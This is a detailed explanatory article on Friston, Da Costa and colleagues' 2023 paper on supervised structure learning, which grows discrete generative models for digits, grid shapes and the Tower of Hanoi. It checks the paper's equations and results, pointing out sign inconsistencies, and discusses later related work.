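# Supervised structure learning: how Karl Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues grow a generative model from data

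## The paper, its authors and the kind of model it builds

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations, such as how the digit someone meant to write produces a pattern of dark pixels, or how an object's position produces a video frame. In most machine learning, a person first decides how many hidden causes there are, how many values each can take and what depends on what, and the program then fits numbers within that structure. In structure learning, the program gets the structure from the data as well. This is hard largely because there are so many possible structures. Ten variables can depend on one another in more than a trillion ways, even if one rules out loops and ignores which variable is which. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use this figure in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* to explain why they do not search through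 all the possibilities.

In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) reduce the search for a model's structure to one decision, repeated for each new observation, about whether the model needs another part or its existing parts can explain the observation. They can do this because they consider only models whose hidden causes take discrete values, and such models can grow in only a few ways. They try the method on handwritten digits, small shapes that move about a grid, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

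### Publication and authorship

Friston and colleagues posted the only version of the preprint on 17 November 2023. The peer-reviewed version by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2024) has the same abstract and is article 108891 in volume 193 of Biological Psychology. The paper has thirteen authors. The first is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London (UCL) who originated the free energy principle on which the method draws, and the second is Lancelot Da Costa. Nine of the thirteen, including Friston and Da Costa, list the research lab of VERSES, a company in Los Angeles, as an affiliation.

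Da Costa listed three affiliations at the time: UCL, VERSES and the mathematics department of Imperial College London. By 2025 he listed only VERSES and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen. The preprint doesn't state who contributed what, so nobody can credit an idea in it to Da Costa alone. His own direction is clearer in his later work. In *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, which he wrote alone, Da Costa (2024) extended the class of models to continuous quantities and to higher orders of motion such as acceleration. A proposal he led for aligning AI agents with people came out in the same month.

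### A shape on a grid

The moving shapes illustrate the vocabulary. One of three shapes sits on a 9-by-9 grid and can move one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. A shape that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite edge. The program receives 81 pixels, each black or white, and a reward signal.

Someone who knew the game would describe any moment of it by the row, the column and the shape. Friston and colleagues call these factors, meaning independent kinds of hidden cause. At any moment, each factor is in one of its latent states (nine rows, nine columns, three shapes). The states are latent because the program has to infer them from pixels rather than receiving "row 4" as an input. Each factor also has paths, which are rules for how one state follows another. The row factor has three paths (stay, move up and move down), while the shape factor has only "stay" because one shape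 never turns into another.

Friston and colleagues use paths where ordinary partially observed Markov decision processes use actions. They compare state and path to position and momentum in physics. An agent may or may not be able to control a path, just as a ball has a velocity whether or not anybody is pushing it. Where the agent does have control, a "policy" in this paper is a combination of paths, one for each factor, rather than a sequence of actions as in much of the planning literature.

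The numbers of the model sit in tables. The likelihood table, A, gives the probability of each outcome under each combination of latent states: with the second shape in row 4 and column 7, how likely is this pixel to be black? The transition tables, B, have one slice for each path and give the probability of each next state. The slice for "stay" has ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere; the slice for "move up" has the ones shifted by a place. Three further tables, C, D and E, cover how paths change, where the states start and which paths are likely at the outset. (Anyone reading the equations should know that a lower-case c stands for something else, the outcomes an agent prefers.)

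Splitting the world into factors makes B much smaller. The slices for row, column and shape hold 495 numbers in total. A model that treated each of the 243 combinations of row, column and shape as a single state, and each combination of moves as a path, would need 531,441. Factoring doesn't shrink the likelihood table, which still needs a column for each of the 243 combinations. If the shapes also came in five colours, it would need 1,215 columns.

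The program keeps running tallies, called Dirichlet counts, in these tables and calculates the probabilities from them. In the grid example, the tallies for black and white at any one pixel, under one combination of states, both start at 1/16. Seeing black once changes them to 17/16 and 1/16, so the estimated probability of black rises from a half to 17/18, about 94 per cent. Tallies of 17 and 1 would give the same estimate, but because they represent more evidence, a single white pixel would then lower it only to 89 per cent, rather than to 50. Friston and colleagues describe a model with low starting counts as more "impressionable". If the counts had started at 1, the first sighting of black would have raised the estimate only to two thirds.

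### The two free energies

Given such a model and an observation, Bayes' rule yields the ideal belief about the hidden states. It also yields the model evidence, the probability that the model gives to the data after averaging over its unknown states and parameters. The averaging is rarely feasible. Active inference, the theory of perception, learning and action in which the paper sits, replaces it with an optimisation. One takes a simplified belief Q, which treats states, paths and table entries as independent of each other, and adjusts it until a quantity called variational free energy is as small as possible:

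F = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is the distance from the prior belief to Q (technically a Kullback–Leibler divergence), so it grows with how far the observation has forced a change of mind. Accuracy is the log probability of the observation given the hidden states, averaged over Q. One can rearrange the same quantity:

F = divergence of Q from the exact belief − log evidence

A divergence cannot fall below zero, so F can never be smaller than the negative log evidence.

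Suppose that the tables are known and only the shape is in doubt. The three shapes are equally likely beforehand, and the image has probability 0.9 under the first shape and 0.05 under each of the others. The evidence is the average of these, one third, and its negative logarithm is 1.099 nats (units of natural logarithm). A program that was certain of the first shape would have a complexity of 1.099 and an accuracy of −0.105, so its free energy would be 1.204. If it instead left 10 per cent of doubt, which is the exact answer here, the free energy would fall to 1.099, its lower bound. "Supervised structure learning" mistakenly states that the free energy is zero when Q is exact, but by the preprint's own equation only the divergence is zero.

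Variational free energy scores an observation that has already come in. To choose an action an agent needs a score for observations it has yet to make, and for this the theory uses expected free energy:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value)

Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states and the entries of its tables. Value is the average log probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, which are written as prior beliefs, so a preferred outcome is one the agent expects. In the grid game, the agent prefers reward to no reward by 4 nats, or about 50 to 1. An agent that minimises G will therefore move a shape to where it expects reward, or to a cell it knows little about.

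The less familiar step is to score models this way too. For a likelihood table, the information gain is the average of ln P(s|o) − ln P(s), where s is the state and o the outcome. By the rules of probability that difference equals ln [P(o,s) / P(o)P(s)], and its average is by definition the mutual information between states and outcomes: how much knowing one tells about the other. If the agent prefers no outcome to any other, the value term is the same constant for every table and drops out of any comparison, which leaves

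G = −mutual information

If three equally likely shapes always produce different images, the shapes and images share ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information. If two of the shapes look exactly alike, the shared information drops to 0.64 nats. More shared information means a lower score, so a table scores low when different hidden states produce distinct data. Friston and colleagues use this score as a prior when they compare a larger model with a smaller one.

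### Three levels of updating and two routes to a structure

The program does all this at three speeds. It infers states and paths with each observation. At the end of a short sequence, it uses the later observations to revise its estimates of the earlier states, then adds to its counts, which is learning. It decides most slowly whether to change the structure, which the authors call selection. An earlier paper, *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, had already treated perception, learning and structure learning as one minimisation of free energy over three timescales.

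The levels depend on each other, since working out which state produced an image requires a decent likelihood table, and filling in the table requires knowing the state. *The phantastic organ*, a review of predictive processing in the brain, describes the same circular dependence between synaptic connections and the states that a brain infers. Selecting a structure requires estimates of both the states and the table, along with their uncertainty, because the evidence for a structure is an average over everything unknown inside it, which a method can't compute if it keeps only the best-fitting weights.

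Candidate structures can come from cutting down a model that is too large or from building on one that starts with almost nothing. In the first approach, called Bayesian model reduction, one fits the large model and then removes parts whenever the evidence rises without them. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* uses this approach to remove links between hidden states and outcomes. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) say that most machine learning works similarly, with a big neural network as the full model and techniques such as pruning to trim it. They see this approach as producing a generalist that one can later specialise, whereas a model grown from nothing is a specialist from the start. The 2023 procedure takes the second approach, adding a state, a path or a factor to the current model, and in the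 digit example it prunes a little afterwards.

*Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* objects to this whole line of work, arguing that recent schemes confuse structure learning with estimating parameters in a fixed state space. The objection seems fair for pruning methods, since a person has to supply the large initial model and everything in the final one was already in it. Growing a model avoids much of the problem, because the initial grid model doesn't fix the number of rows or shapes. But Friston, Da Costa and colleagues did list the parts a model may acquire and define outcomes pixel by pixel, so the program still chooses within a space that people laid out, though a much larger one than in pruning.

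### What "supervised" means here

Friston and colleagues use "supervised" in the title to mean that somebody arranges the observations in an order from which the model can learn, and that the learner takes no action to select them. This differs from the usual meaning, in which every training example carries a label. The order matters because the model grows one observation at a time and depends heavily on what comes first.

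Motion illustrates the first condition, since a model that received the frames of a video in random order would never learn that anything moves. Still images, by contrast, should arrive in no systematic order. The second condition holds only while the model is acquiring its structure. Afterwards, in the grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, the agent gets control of some paths and explores for itself. The digit example does use labels in the usual sense. The program is told which digit it is looking at and has to discover only the styles of writing, and the authors call this case semi-supervised. In the abstract they also describe the models as constructed "autodidactically", which is true of the assembly, although a person chose the training examples and how to present them.

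### Why discrete states

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. This requires everything in the network to vary smoothly, but the number of shapes in a world changes in whole steps. In a discrete model, adding a fourth shape means adding a set of columns to a table, and one can compute the evidence with and without them. The program also fits the model without gradients, by repeating a fixed set of update formulas until the beliefs settle, usually within a couple of rounds.

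Friston and colleagues emphasize uncertainty about parameters most. Dirichlet counts represent this uncertainty automatically, and comparing structures requires it. Expected information gain is also simple to compute when it is a sum over a table. A belief can have several peaks (row 2 or row 8, but nothing in between), and one large likelihood table replaces a stack of nonlinear layers, so there is no network architecture to design.

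They also say that explainability "is assured" because discrete states can have meanings that people understand. That claim looks too strong. A learned state is a numbered column, and a person still has to look at the pixels it predicts and name it. This is easy for a shape on a grid but might not be easy for a state learned from messier data.

Friston and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their discrete model. Its tables contain no information that row 4 lies next to row 5, or that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, whereas a convolutional network has the second fact built in and can share weights across the image. The discrete model has to fill each column separately, so it needs more parameters. It is also slow. Updating on one image can take a few hundred milliseconds, and processing 10,000 digits takes about an hour. Friston and colleagues would use model evidence to choose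 between discrete and continuous models, but they do not run that comparison, and at the time they knew of no full treatment of expected free energy over continuous trajectories.

Two years later, Da Costa and colleagues wrote that discrete models "scale poorly to high dimensions" and paired them with continuous ones. They still listed learning structure and parameters jointly at scale as the main unsolved problem. The likelihood table for the grid illustrates the scaling problem, since every new factor multiplies the number of columns.

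## Deciding whether the model needs another part

For each new observation, Friston and colleagues compare the current model, which they call the parent, with an augmented model that has one more part. In the digit example, the extra part is always a latent state that represents another style of writing the digit. The parent model assigns the new image to the most likely style already in the table, while the augmented model assigns it to a new style.

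### The log odds and the algorithm

Write m for the parent model, m′ for the augmented one and o for the observation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each model after the observation is its evidence times its prior probability, divided by P(o). The P(o) cancels when one takes the ratio, and logarithms turn the rest into a sum:

ln [P(m|o) / P(m′|o)] = [ln P(o|m) − ln P(o|m′)] + [ln P(m) − ln P(m′)]

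This is equation 5 of the preprint, which labels the first bracket ΔF and the second ΔG. A positive total favours the parent and a negative one favours growth. ΔF is a difference between log evidences, each of which the program approximates by the negative variational free energy.

So far this is ordinary Bayesian model comparison. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, ΔG would be zero and the choice would depend only on the evidence. Friston and colleagues object that equal priors would treat new and familiar causes as equally common at every stage, although new causes become rarer as data accumulate. They therefore treat choosing a model as an action and give a higher prior probability to the model with the lower expected free energy. For the digits, this is the model with more mutual information.

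The signs in the preprint's equations 3 and 5 conflict. By equation 3, prior probability rises as G falls, so ln P(m) − ln P(m′) should equal G(m′) − G(m), but equation 5 has G(m) − G(m′). If the parent's table holds 0.32 nats of mutual information and the augmented one 0.46, ΔG should be −0.14, which slightly favours growth, but the printed formula gives +0.14, which counts against it. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) repeat the equation with the same signs in *From pixels to planning*, but they also write that one should add a cause only when expected free energy decreases, so the intended direction is clear.

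Algorithm 1 in the preprint carries out this comparison. It starts with the parent as the best model and a best score of zero, then builds the augmented models one at a time and computes ΔF for each. It rejects any candidate whose ΔF is not below the best score so far. Otherwise it computes ΔG and accepts the candidate only if ΔG is above zero. An accepted candidate becomes the best model, and its ΔF becomes the best score. After trying every candidate, the algorithm returns only the best model.

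According to a comment beside it, the second test checks whether mutual information has increased, so ΔG must mean G(m) − G(m′) here. But the algorithm defines ΔG using the log priors instead. Coding that definition literally, with the priors of equation 3, would result in accepting only parts that reduce mutual information.

Apart from their signs, Equation 5 and Algorithm 1 also differ in the rule they apply. Equation 5 adds the two terms, so a large gain in evidence could outweigh a small loss of mutual information, whereas Algorithm 1 rejects any part that loses mutual information. The intended rule seems to be to accept a part if it raises the evidence without losing mutual information, and to choose the one with the most evidence if several qualify.

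### The evidence test on one image

The size of the evidence term is easy to work out for a simplified case. Suppose a style has stored one image of 512 pixels, each plainly black or white, and the counts for black and white at every pixel started at 1/16. The stored style now gives a probability of 17/18 to the colour it has seen and 1/18 to the other. An unused style gives each colour a half. A pixel that matches the stored image therefore favours the old style by ln(17/9), or 0.64 nats, and a mismatch favours a new style by ln 9, or 2.20 nats. With k mismatches,

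ΔF = 0.64 × (512 − k) − 2.20 × k

which falls below zero at about 115 mismatches, a little over a fifth of the image. An unused style predicts nothing, so the program adds one only when the best stored style predicts the image worse than a coin toss for each pixel would.

The threshold depends on the starting counts, which the modeller chooses. With counts of 1 instead of 1/16, it would have been about 212 mismatches, and the program would have found far fewer styles. The threshold also depends on how many images a style has stored. After ten identical images, a style makes firmer predictions, and about 70 mismatches are enough to justify a new one.

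Programming this test also requires choosing between the logarithm of an average probability, as above, and the average of the logarithm. In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), including Friston and Da Costa, translated the code for Friston's later models into Python and found that the published equations average the logarithms while the code takes the logarithm of the averages. In the 512-pixel example, scoring each pixel by its average logarithm, without also updating the counts, would add 8 nats in favor of the old style for every match and 8 nats in favor of a new style for every mismatch. The program would then keep the old style even with mismatches in up to half the image.

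### The information test

A single pixel can illustrate the information term. Suppose a table has two states, one of which has produced black once and the other white once, ignoring the starting counts. The state fully determines the colour, so the mutual information between them is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The third observation is grey, which the program treats as half black and half white. If the program assigns it to the black state, the counts there become 1.5 black and 0.5 white, and the mutual information drops to 0.32 nats. If it adds a new state instead, the mutual information is 0.46 nats, because two of the three states still determine the colour.

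Both results are below the original 0.69, so the decision depends on which tables the program compares. If it compared the augmented table with the parent's table from before the grey pixel arrived, it would reject the new state and put the pixel in an old one, which lowers the mutual information even more. The comparison makes sense only if both tables include the observation, and the text under equation 5 does define both from counts updated with it. However, in a caption to the digit results, Friston and colleagues write as if the comparison were with the earlier table. They say that accepting a new style never lowers the mutual information, whereas updating an old style can.

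When the information test compares two updated tables, it cannot reject a new state, except through a small effect of the starting counts. Putting an observation into an old state is equivalent to giving it a state of its own and then merging the two, and merging states can never increase the information they carry about the outcome (the data processing inequality). Preferences make no difference, since the overall frequency of each outcome is the same whichever state holds the observation. Nearly every decision therefore depends on the evidence test. Adding the terms as in equation 5 would rarely change the result either, because one image among a thousand barely shifts the mutual information, while an image with 150 mismatches favours a new style by 99 nats of evidence. Friston and colleagues report no run without the information test, so it is unclear whether it ever changed a decision.

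### A prior on the number of styles

For the digits, Friston and colleagues add a third term. They assume that each digit has N = 128 possible styles, all equally common. If the program has found n of them, the probability that the next image has a familiar style is p = n/N, and the log odds gain

ΔH = ln p − ln(1 − p)

With one style found, this term is ln(1/127), or −4.84 nats in favour of a new style, which moves the threshold of 115 mismatches by less than two pixels. The term reaches zero at 64 styles and then counts against adding more. At 128 it becomes infinite, so the model cannot grow past 128 styles. Algorithm 1 has no line for this term, but a programmer would presumably add it to ΔF.

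Friston and colleagues calculate that about 880 images would make it 99.9 per cent certain that all 128 styles had appeared at least once, but their formula gives the chance of having seen one particular style. The chance of having seen all 128 after 880 images is about 88 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 1,500 images. The error has no practical effect because they used 2,048 images per digit.

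They call this prior naïve and mention nonparametric Bayesian priors as an alternative. The best known of these, the Chinese restaurant process, sets no limit on the number of states. After t observations, it gives a new state a probability of α/(t + α), where α is a chosen constant, and gives each existing state a probability proportional to how often it has occurred. If α is 1 and the first 100 images all had the same style, it would favour that style over a new one by 4.6 nats. The naïve prior would still favour a new style by 4.84 nats, because it counts the styles found and ignores how often they recur. The Chinese restaurant process comes closer to the authors' premise that novelty becomes rarer with experience. Neither prior matters much for an image of 512 pixels, but in a problem with nine outcomes a few nats could determine whether the model gets another part.

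### Handwritten digits

Friston and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They took the first 2,048 training images of each digit, smoothed them, evened out the contrast and kept the 512 most informative of the 784 pixels. The program started with one style for each digit. As it processed more images, the number of styles rose quickly and then more slowly. Most digits ended up with about 50 common styles and others that occurred once or twice. The digit 1 had the fewest styles, with about 16 accounting for most images, and 8 had the most.

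To classify an image, the program infers which digit is most likely to have produced it. According to the text, it classified about 96 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly, when the best methods of the time exceeded 99 per cent. But the caption to these results refers to the 20,480 images "ingested or assimilated", which are the training images. If the caption is correct, the 96 per cent is little guide to accuracy on new images. A similar accuracy on new images is plausible given the 2024 follow-up by Friston and colleagues. Its program built a layered model from 13 images of each digit, filled in the counts with 10,000 training images and classified 95.1 per cent correctly. According to the text, that result is for 1,000 unseen images, although the caption also mentions training images.

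Nearest-neighbour matching, which copies the label of the most similar training image, is a useful comparison because its only learning is storing the images. It scores about 97 per cent on MNIST when it can search all 60,000 training images. The structure learner's slightly lower score is respectable, since it had a third as many images and condensed them into a smaller set of typical ones. But the result gives no reason to think that the learned structure captures more about digits than a good collection of examples would.

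Friston and colleagues attribute the gap with the best methods partly to the missing information about neighbouring pixels. They also point out that the program learns the styles of each digit separately, so a slant or thick stroke learned for 7 doesn't help with 9. A model with separate factors for features such as rotation and stroke width could share that knowledge across digits, but they did not try one here.

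Friston and colleagues put more weight on the program's estimate of how probable an image is under the model as a whole, which is called its evidence. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent for the few thousand digits with the highest evidence. In the follow-up, the program classified 99.8 per cent of the higher-evidence half of the images correctly, which implies about 90 per cent for the other half. This would be useful because a user could have a person check the doubtful images. But other classifiers are also more accurate when they are more confident, and neither paper tests whether evidence predicts errors better than those classifiers' confidence scores do.

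### Pruning the result

After growing the model, Friston and colleagues pruned it by Bayesian model reduction, which can score a smaller model without going back to the data. Let a be the starting counts, **a** the counts after learning and a′ the starting counts of a reduced model, in which some entries are close to zero. Then

ΔF = ln B(**a**) + ln B(a′) − ln B(a) − ln B(**a** + a′ − a)

where B is the beta function, which normalises a Dirichlet distribution. As in equation 5, a negative value favours the alternative, here the smaller model. Take a pixel that has been black in all ten images of some style. Removing the 1/16 count for white raises the log evidence by 0.86 nats, since the full model had reserved some probability for a colour that never came.

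Pruning the digit model removed 65,448 of its 2,336,768 parameters (2.8 per cent) and raised the log evidence by 5.53 nats per pixel. Accuracy rose from 96.12 to 96.14 per cent, a difference of two images in 10,000. The pruning works as it should in theory, but this difference is too small to support Friston and colleagues' expectation that the reduced model will generalise slightly better.

The parameter count is a better guide to the model's size. Each style has two counts for each of 512 pixels, or 1,024 parameters, so 2,336,768 parameters make exactly 2,282 styles. That averages 228 per digit, although the assumed prior should have stopped growth at 128. Perhaps the reported run used a larger N, or the code applied the prior more loosely than the formula. An attempt to reproduce the experiment with 128 styles per digit is unlikely to give these numbers.

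### Whether expected free energy can serve as a prior

The prior in equation 5 depends on the new image, because the program computes G from counts that already include it. A prior probability should not depend on the observation it will be combined with. Here the calculation uses the image twice, in the evidence and in the prior. Using the counts from before the image would avoid this, but then the new state's column would be empty and its effect on the mutual information would not depend on the image.

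Friston and colleagues could reply that choosing a model is an action, and that we should judge actions by their expected results. On this view, G estimates how informative the model will be from now on, and that estimate can properly use everything seen so far. This is a reasonable defence of the information test as a rule for deciding what to keep. It does not support the claim that equation 5 gives the log odds of one model being true against another, because a model's usefulness is different from its probability. Algorithm 1 fits the defence better because it keeps the two tests separate.

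The rule also does not follow from active inference as such. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives perception, action and parameter learning by minimising a single divergence between probability distributions, using standard methods and no expected free energy. For action, his criterion differs from a version of expected free energy only by an entropy term, so the two approaches may often agree in practice. But if an agent can do without expected free energy even when choosing actions, there is little reason it must be used to choose models. Kenny takes the model's structure as given and offers no rival rule for growing it. The evidence term comes straight from Bayes' rule, while the information term rests on an analogy with action and on an older idea in neuroscience, cited by Friston and colleagues, that good representations preserve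 as much information as possible.

Later work doesn't always keep the term. *SPM*, a review of the software package that contains Friston's routines, describes growth only as a trade-off between accuracy gained and complexity added, which is the evidence test. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) starts with equal prior probabilities for all models and uses the information gain to select actions instead. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to tell it most about which model is right. That avoids counting the data twice. The 2024 follow-up instead gave every distinct pattern in a small training set its own column, on the grounds that distinct columns maximise the mutual information. Zaghw and colleagues describe the code for this as a fast approximation that doesn't execute the model-comparison equations.

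### Whether growth by fixed moves is structure learning

In *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*, Rutar and colleagues (2022) raise the more basic objection that such schemes only estimate parameters. The clearest example is the 2020 concept-learning model by Smith and colleagues. It had a stock of unused states from the start, so when it "discovered" a concept, it began to fill in a column that was already in its table.

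The 2023 procedure has no such stock, but a critic could say that this makes no real difference, because a table that gains columns as needed behaves like a table with endless blank columns, of which the program uses a few. Nonparametric Bayesian models describe growth this way, as inference over infinitely many possible states. The list of moves is also fixed, so the program cannot switch from describing an image by pixels to describing it by strokes, or add a kind of part that its designers left out. Zaghw and colleagues acknowledge the general point when they write that broader comparisons between structures need "an explicit candidate family".

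In this form, the objection seems to apply to any program. A system that writes its own models as computer code still works within a programming language, so every model it could write is in some sense there from the start. If that disqualifies a method, no algorithm learns structure. It is more useful to ask how much of the final model someone had to specify in advance. In the digit example, someone had to specify the two factors, the digit labels and the 128 styles, so the program had to find only how many styles were in use and what they looked like.

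Rutar and colleagues' argument is stronger when such procedures are offered as an account of the brain, because an explanation of how people acquire new kinds of concept can't assume a complete list of those kinds. In *It Is What It Isn't*, Olesen, Mikuš and colleagues (2026) respond to a related worry by giving up the idea that structure learning is a form of inference. They model it as the outcome of constraints that act on a learner over time, and emphasize how learning unfolds when the evidence is ambiguous. Their model is a proof of concept, so it isn't yet a tested alternative.

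## Ordering the data and letting the agent explore

In the digit example, the model could only grow by adding another style. When the data include movement, it can add a state, a path or a factor. Friston and colleagues limit the number of comparisons by letting only the most recent factor grow, so someone has to show the program its observations in a strict order.

### The recipe for growth

Each observation is now a pair of frames, since a single frame can't show movement. The first pair gives the model one state. While the latest factor has only the "stay" path, the program tests adding states to it. Once that factor has a second path, the program tests only adding another path or a new factor. A new factor starts with two states and a "stay" path, and from then on only that factor can grow. The program accepts or rejects each addition using the evidence and information tests already described.

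Read literally, the numbered recipe in the preprint allows a new path only for factors that already have one besides "stay", so no factor could ever gain its first. The preceding paragraph allows a new path as soon as a factor has two states, and a working program has to follow that rule.

The teaching sequence for the grid begins with the first shape at rest in each of the nine rows of the first column. The shape then moves up and down from each of those rows. Next, it rests in each column of the first row, then moves left and right from each of those columns. The other two shapes come last, at rest in the top left corner.

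Each step depends on the one before. When a shape stays put, the path is already given because the table for "stay" is fixed in advance, so an unfamiliar image must be a new state. After learning all nine rows, the program can recognise a shape in row 4 and then in row 3, so it only needs a rule that links them. If the movement had come first, both images would have been unfamiliar and the program would have had no known states to link.

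A new factor has to appear under the first state of every earlier factor for a similar reason. If the second shape first appeared in the middle of the grid, where the program had not been shown any images, the program would have to work out the row, the column and the shape from an image that matches nothing in its table. In the corner, the program already has the first row and first column, and only the shape is new. The program then treats the images it has already stored as images of the first shape, so the new factor needs two states from the start.

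This procedure can separate one factor from the next only through movement. If the shapes also came in colours, the program would treat the first shape in a new colour as a fourth shape, because the shape factor has only its "stay" path and can still gain new states. Two properties that never change would therefore end up in one factor. Friston and colleagues attribute the separation of factors on the grid largely to how the objects move.

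### Three shapes on a grid

The program recovered the row, column and shape factors from this sequence, with the right states and paths, in about 30 seconds on a personal computer. The sequence as described needs 57 pairs of frames: 27 for the rows, 27 for the columns and three for the shapes.

Those pairs show only 19 of the 243 combinations of row, column and shape. The model had not been shown the first shape in the middle of the grid, or the other two shapes moving. It could predict that moving the second shape down would take it to the second row, but not which pixels would then be black.

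To fill these gaps, Friston and colleagues gave the agent control of the row and column paths and let it choose moves by expected free energy. At first, the expected information gain about the likelihood table matters most. If the counts start at 1/16, the formula for this gain in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* gives 0.60 nats for a pixel in a combination the agent has never seen, and 0.12 after one visit. Over all 81 pixels, the gain is about 49 nats for a new combination, 10 for one seen once, 5.4 for one seen twice and 3.7 for one seen three times. The preference for reward adds at most 4 nats, so the agent should try every combination a few times before it settles on the reward.

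The simulation roughly matches this estimate. The expected information gain fell sharply after about 80 moves, when the agent had covered most of the 81 cells. By about 300 moves it was taking each shape to its rewarded position and leaving it there. (The figure of 300 is from a caption. The main text puts the change at about 512 moves, which is the length of the run.)

Factoring doesn't shrink the likelihood table, so the agent still had to take each shape to every cell, as would a program that stored every distinct picture as a state. But factoring reduced what the agent had to learn about movement. It had learned "down" from one shape in one column, and it could steer the other two shapes anywhere without learning it again.

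### The Tower of Hanoi

In this version of the puzzle, three coloured balls sit on three towers, and only the top ball of a tower can move. The classic rule against putting a larger disc on a smaller one does not apply. The program receives nine positions, each either empty or one of three colours. Its training sequence shows every arrangement at rest and then every allowed move.

The program explained the sequence with one factor and seven paths. The preprint lists 380 states for this factor in the text but 60 in the caption to the results. The correct number is 60, because three balls can stand in a row in 3! = 6 orders and each row can be cut into three towers in 10 ways if some towers can be empty, which gives 6 × 10 = 60 arrangements.

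The seven paths match the six moves possible when each tower holds one ball, plus "stay". But only six of the 60 arrangements allow six moves. Another 36 occupy two towers and allow four, and the remaining 18 have all the balls on one tower and allow two. Across all 60 arrangements, the six moving paths have room for 360 transitions, but the puzzle has only 216 legal moves. After training, some paths were nearly empty, and Friston and colleagues let the agent try moves to find out what those paths did. With no target to aim for, it concentrated on the paths it had learned least about.

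They then set 100 problems that needed between one and five moves, and gave the agent eight moves for each. The target was a mild preference, about 3 to 1, for the right contents at each position. The agent solved every problem when it planned five moves ahead. On problems that needed four moves, it succeeded about 85 per cent of the time when it planned four moves ahead and about 40 per cent when it planned two.

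The perfect score is good evidence that the learned transitions were correct. It is weaker evidence that the agent can plan, because any search program with a complete list of the 216 moves could find the shortest route between any two of the 60 arrangements. It also doesn't test generalisation, since the training sequence included every arrangement and every move.

### What happens without the right order

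If the frames were shuffled, a shape on the grid would seem to jump from any row to any other. The program would add paths for these arbitrary jumps instead of learning "up" and "down".

The program also can't correct an omission, because it has no step that reopens a factor or merges two of them. If the teacher left out the ninth row, the row factor would already be closed when the shape first appeared there, and the program might well treat the ninth row as a new kind of cause. A movement that appeared late would create a similar problem, because earlier factors can't gain paths either.

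A more serious problem for the demonstrations is that the training sequence comes from a model that already contains the structure the program is supposed to learn. The MATLAB routine that generates the sequence takes a complete model and works through its factors, states and paths in the required order. Friston and colleagues describe the result as "effectively duplicating a model". This is a fair test of whether the program can recover a structure from a well-arranged demonstration, but it doesn't show that the program could find structure in data nobody had arranged. The digits needed no such sequence, though the program took far longer to process them than the moving examples, which took about a minute.

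Friston and colleagues say that learning a structure this way, and then exploring it with a few hundred observations, is "difficult or impossible" with standard methods such as manifold learning or nonparametric Bayes. They ran none of those methods, and nothing in the paper supports "impossible". A fair comparison would give another method the same ordered pairs and the same control over the shapes. That might make the task quite easy, because a run of still images follows a run of moving ones, which shows where each factor ends. The task may well be difficult for a method that receives unordered images, but then much of the success here would be due to the order.

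These methods currently do worse than their competitors on larger problems. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, which relates active inference to other theories of decision-making, describes automated structure discovery on the scale of modern deep reinforcement learning as "still out of reach" for these methods.

Friston and colleagues say that outside a simulation, the world supplies much of the order that suits learning. An object usually stays in view long enough for someone to learn what it looks like, then it moves, and later something new appears. They even call structure learning a "structure teaching problem", in which teachers and learners evolve together.

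This is a good reply to the worry about shuffled frames, since ordinary video already comes in order. It is weaker on the other requirements, as Friston and colleagues partly concede. A street scene doesn't show every movement of one car before the next car arrives, and new objects don't all first appear in the same corner. They suggest that an agent could compare different curricula by their expected free energy, but leave this for future work.

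### Learning a game from random play

Work from 2025 depends less on a teacher. *AXIOM* (2025) learns games with an object-centred model that expands, and in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston and colleagues replace the teaching sequence with random play. They use a small arcade game on a 12-by-9 screen, in which a paddle returns a ball that knocks out rows of targets. Only the central targets bring a reward, and the player loses points for missing the ball or getting hit by a bomb. The program receives the 108 pixels and three other channels for reward, punishment and the position of the paddle.

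The program first uses 10,000 frames of random play to find which channels vary together. It groups channels with high mutual information and gives each group a hidden state. Each distinct pattern within a group then becomes a state. Zaghw and colleagues illustrate this with two channels that go through the patterns (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1), which the program records as states 1, 2, 2 and 3. The finished model has two levels, with a single factor at the top whose states represent short stretches of play.

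The program then processes random games of 100 frames that include at least one reward. After each game, it discards transitions that lead to a loss, along with any state that has no route to or from a rewarded state within 32 steps. It stops once it has found 64 rewarded states that can be reached from each other. This took about 170 games and produced a model with over 2,000 top-level states. Removing dead ends reduced that number to 986.

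The agent plays for itself only after this, working backwards from rewarded states to find the shortest route. In each of 50 games of 200 frames, it won 11 rewards, the most possible in that time, and had no losses. The game has 258,552 possible transitions, and Friston and colleagues estimate that expert play needs only about 1,000 of them.

This result is much stronger than the one on the grid, because nobody had to know the structure of the game to prepare the training data. But the researchers still made important choices. They marked some outcomes as rewards and others as losses, and kept only the games with a reward. The paper doesn't report how many random games it took to find 170 of them. The researchers also chose when to stop training. When training stopped at 32 mutually reachable rewarded states instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames. Friston and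 colleagues acknowledge that one has to try different stopping points, because nobody knows in advance how much training a game needs.

In the grid model, rows, columns and shapes are separate factors, so the agent can apply a movement it learned with one shape to another. The top level of the game model, which was learned without a curriculum, has no separate factors for the ball, the paddle and the bombs. Friston and colleagues write that curated data could have let the agent discover such factors, and they list the need to see all the allowed transitions as a limitation. They also think it highly unlikely that the method would ever learn chess, because it searches for cycles that lead from one reward to the next and a game of chess ends at checkmate.

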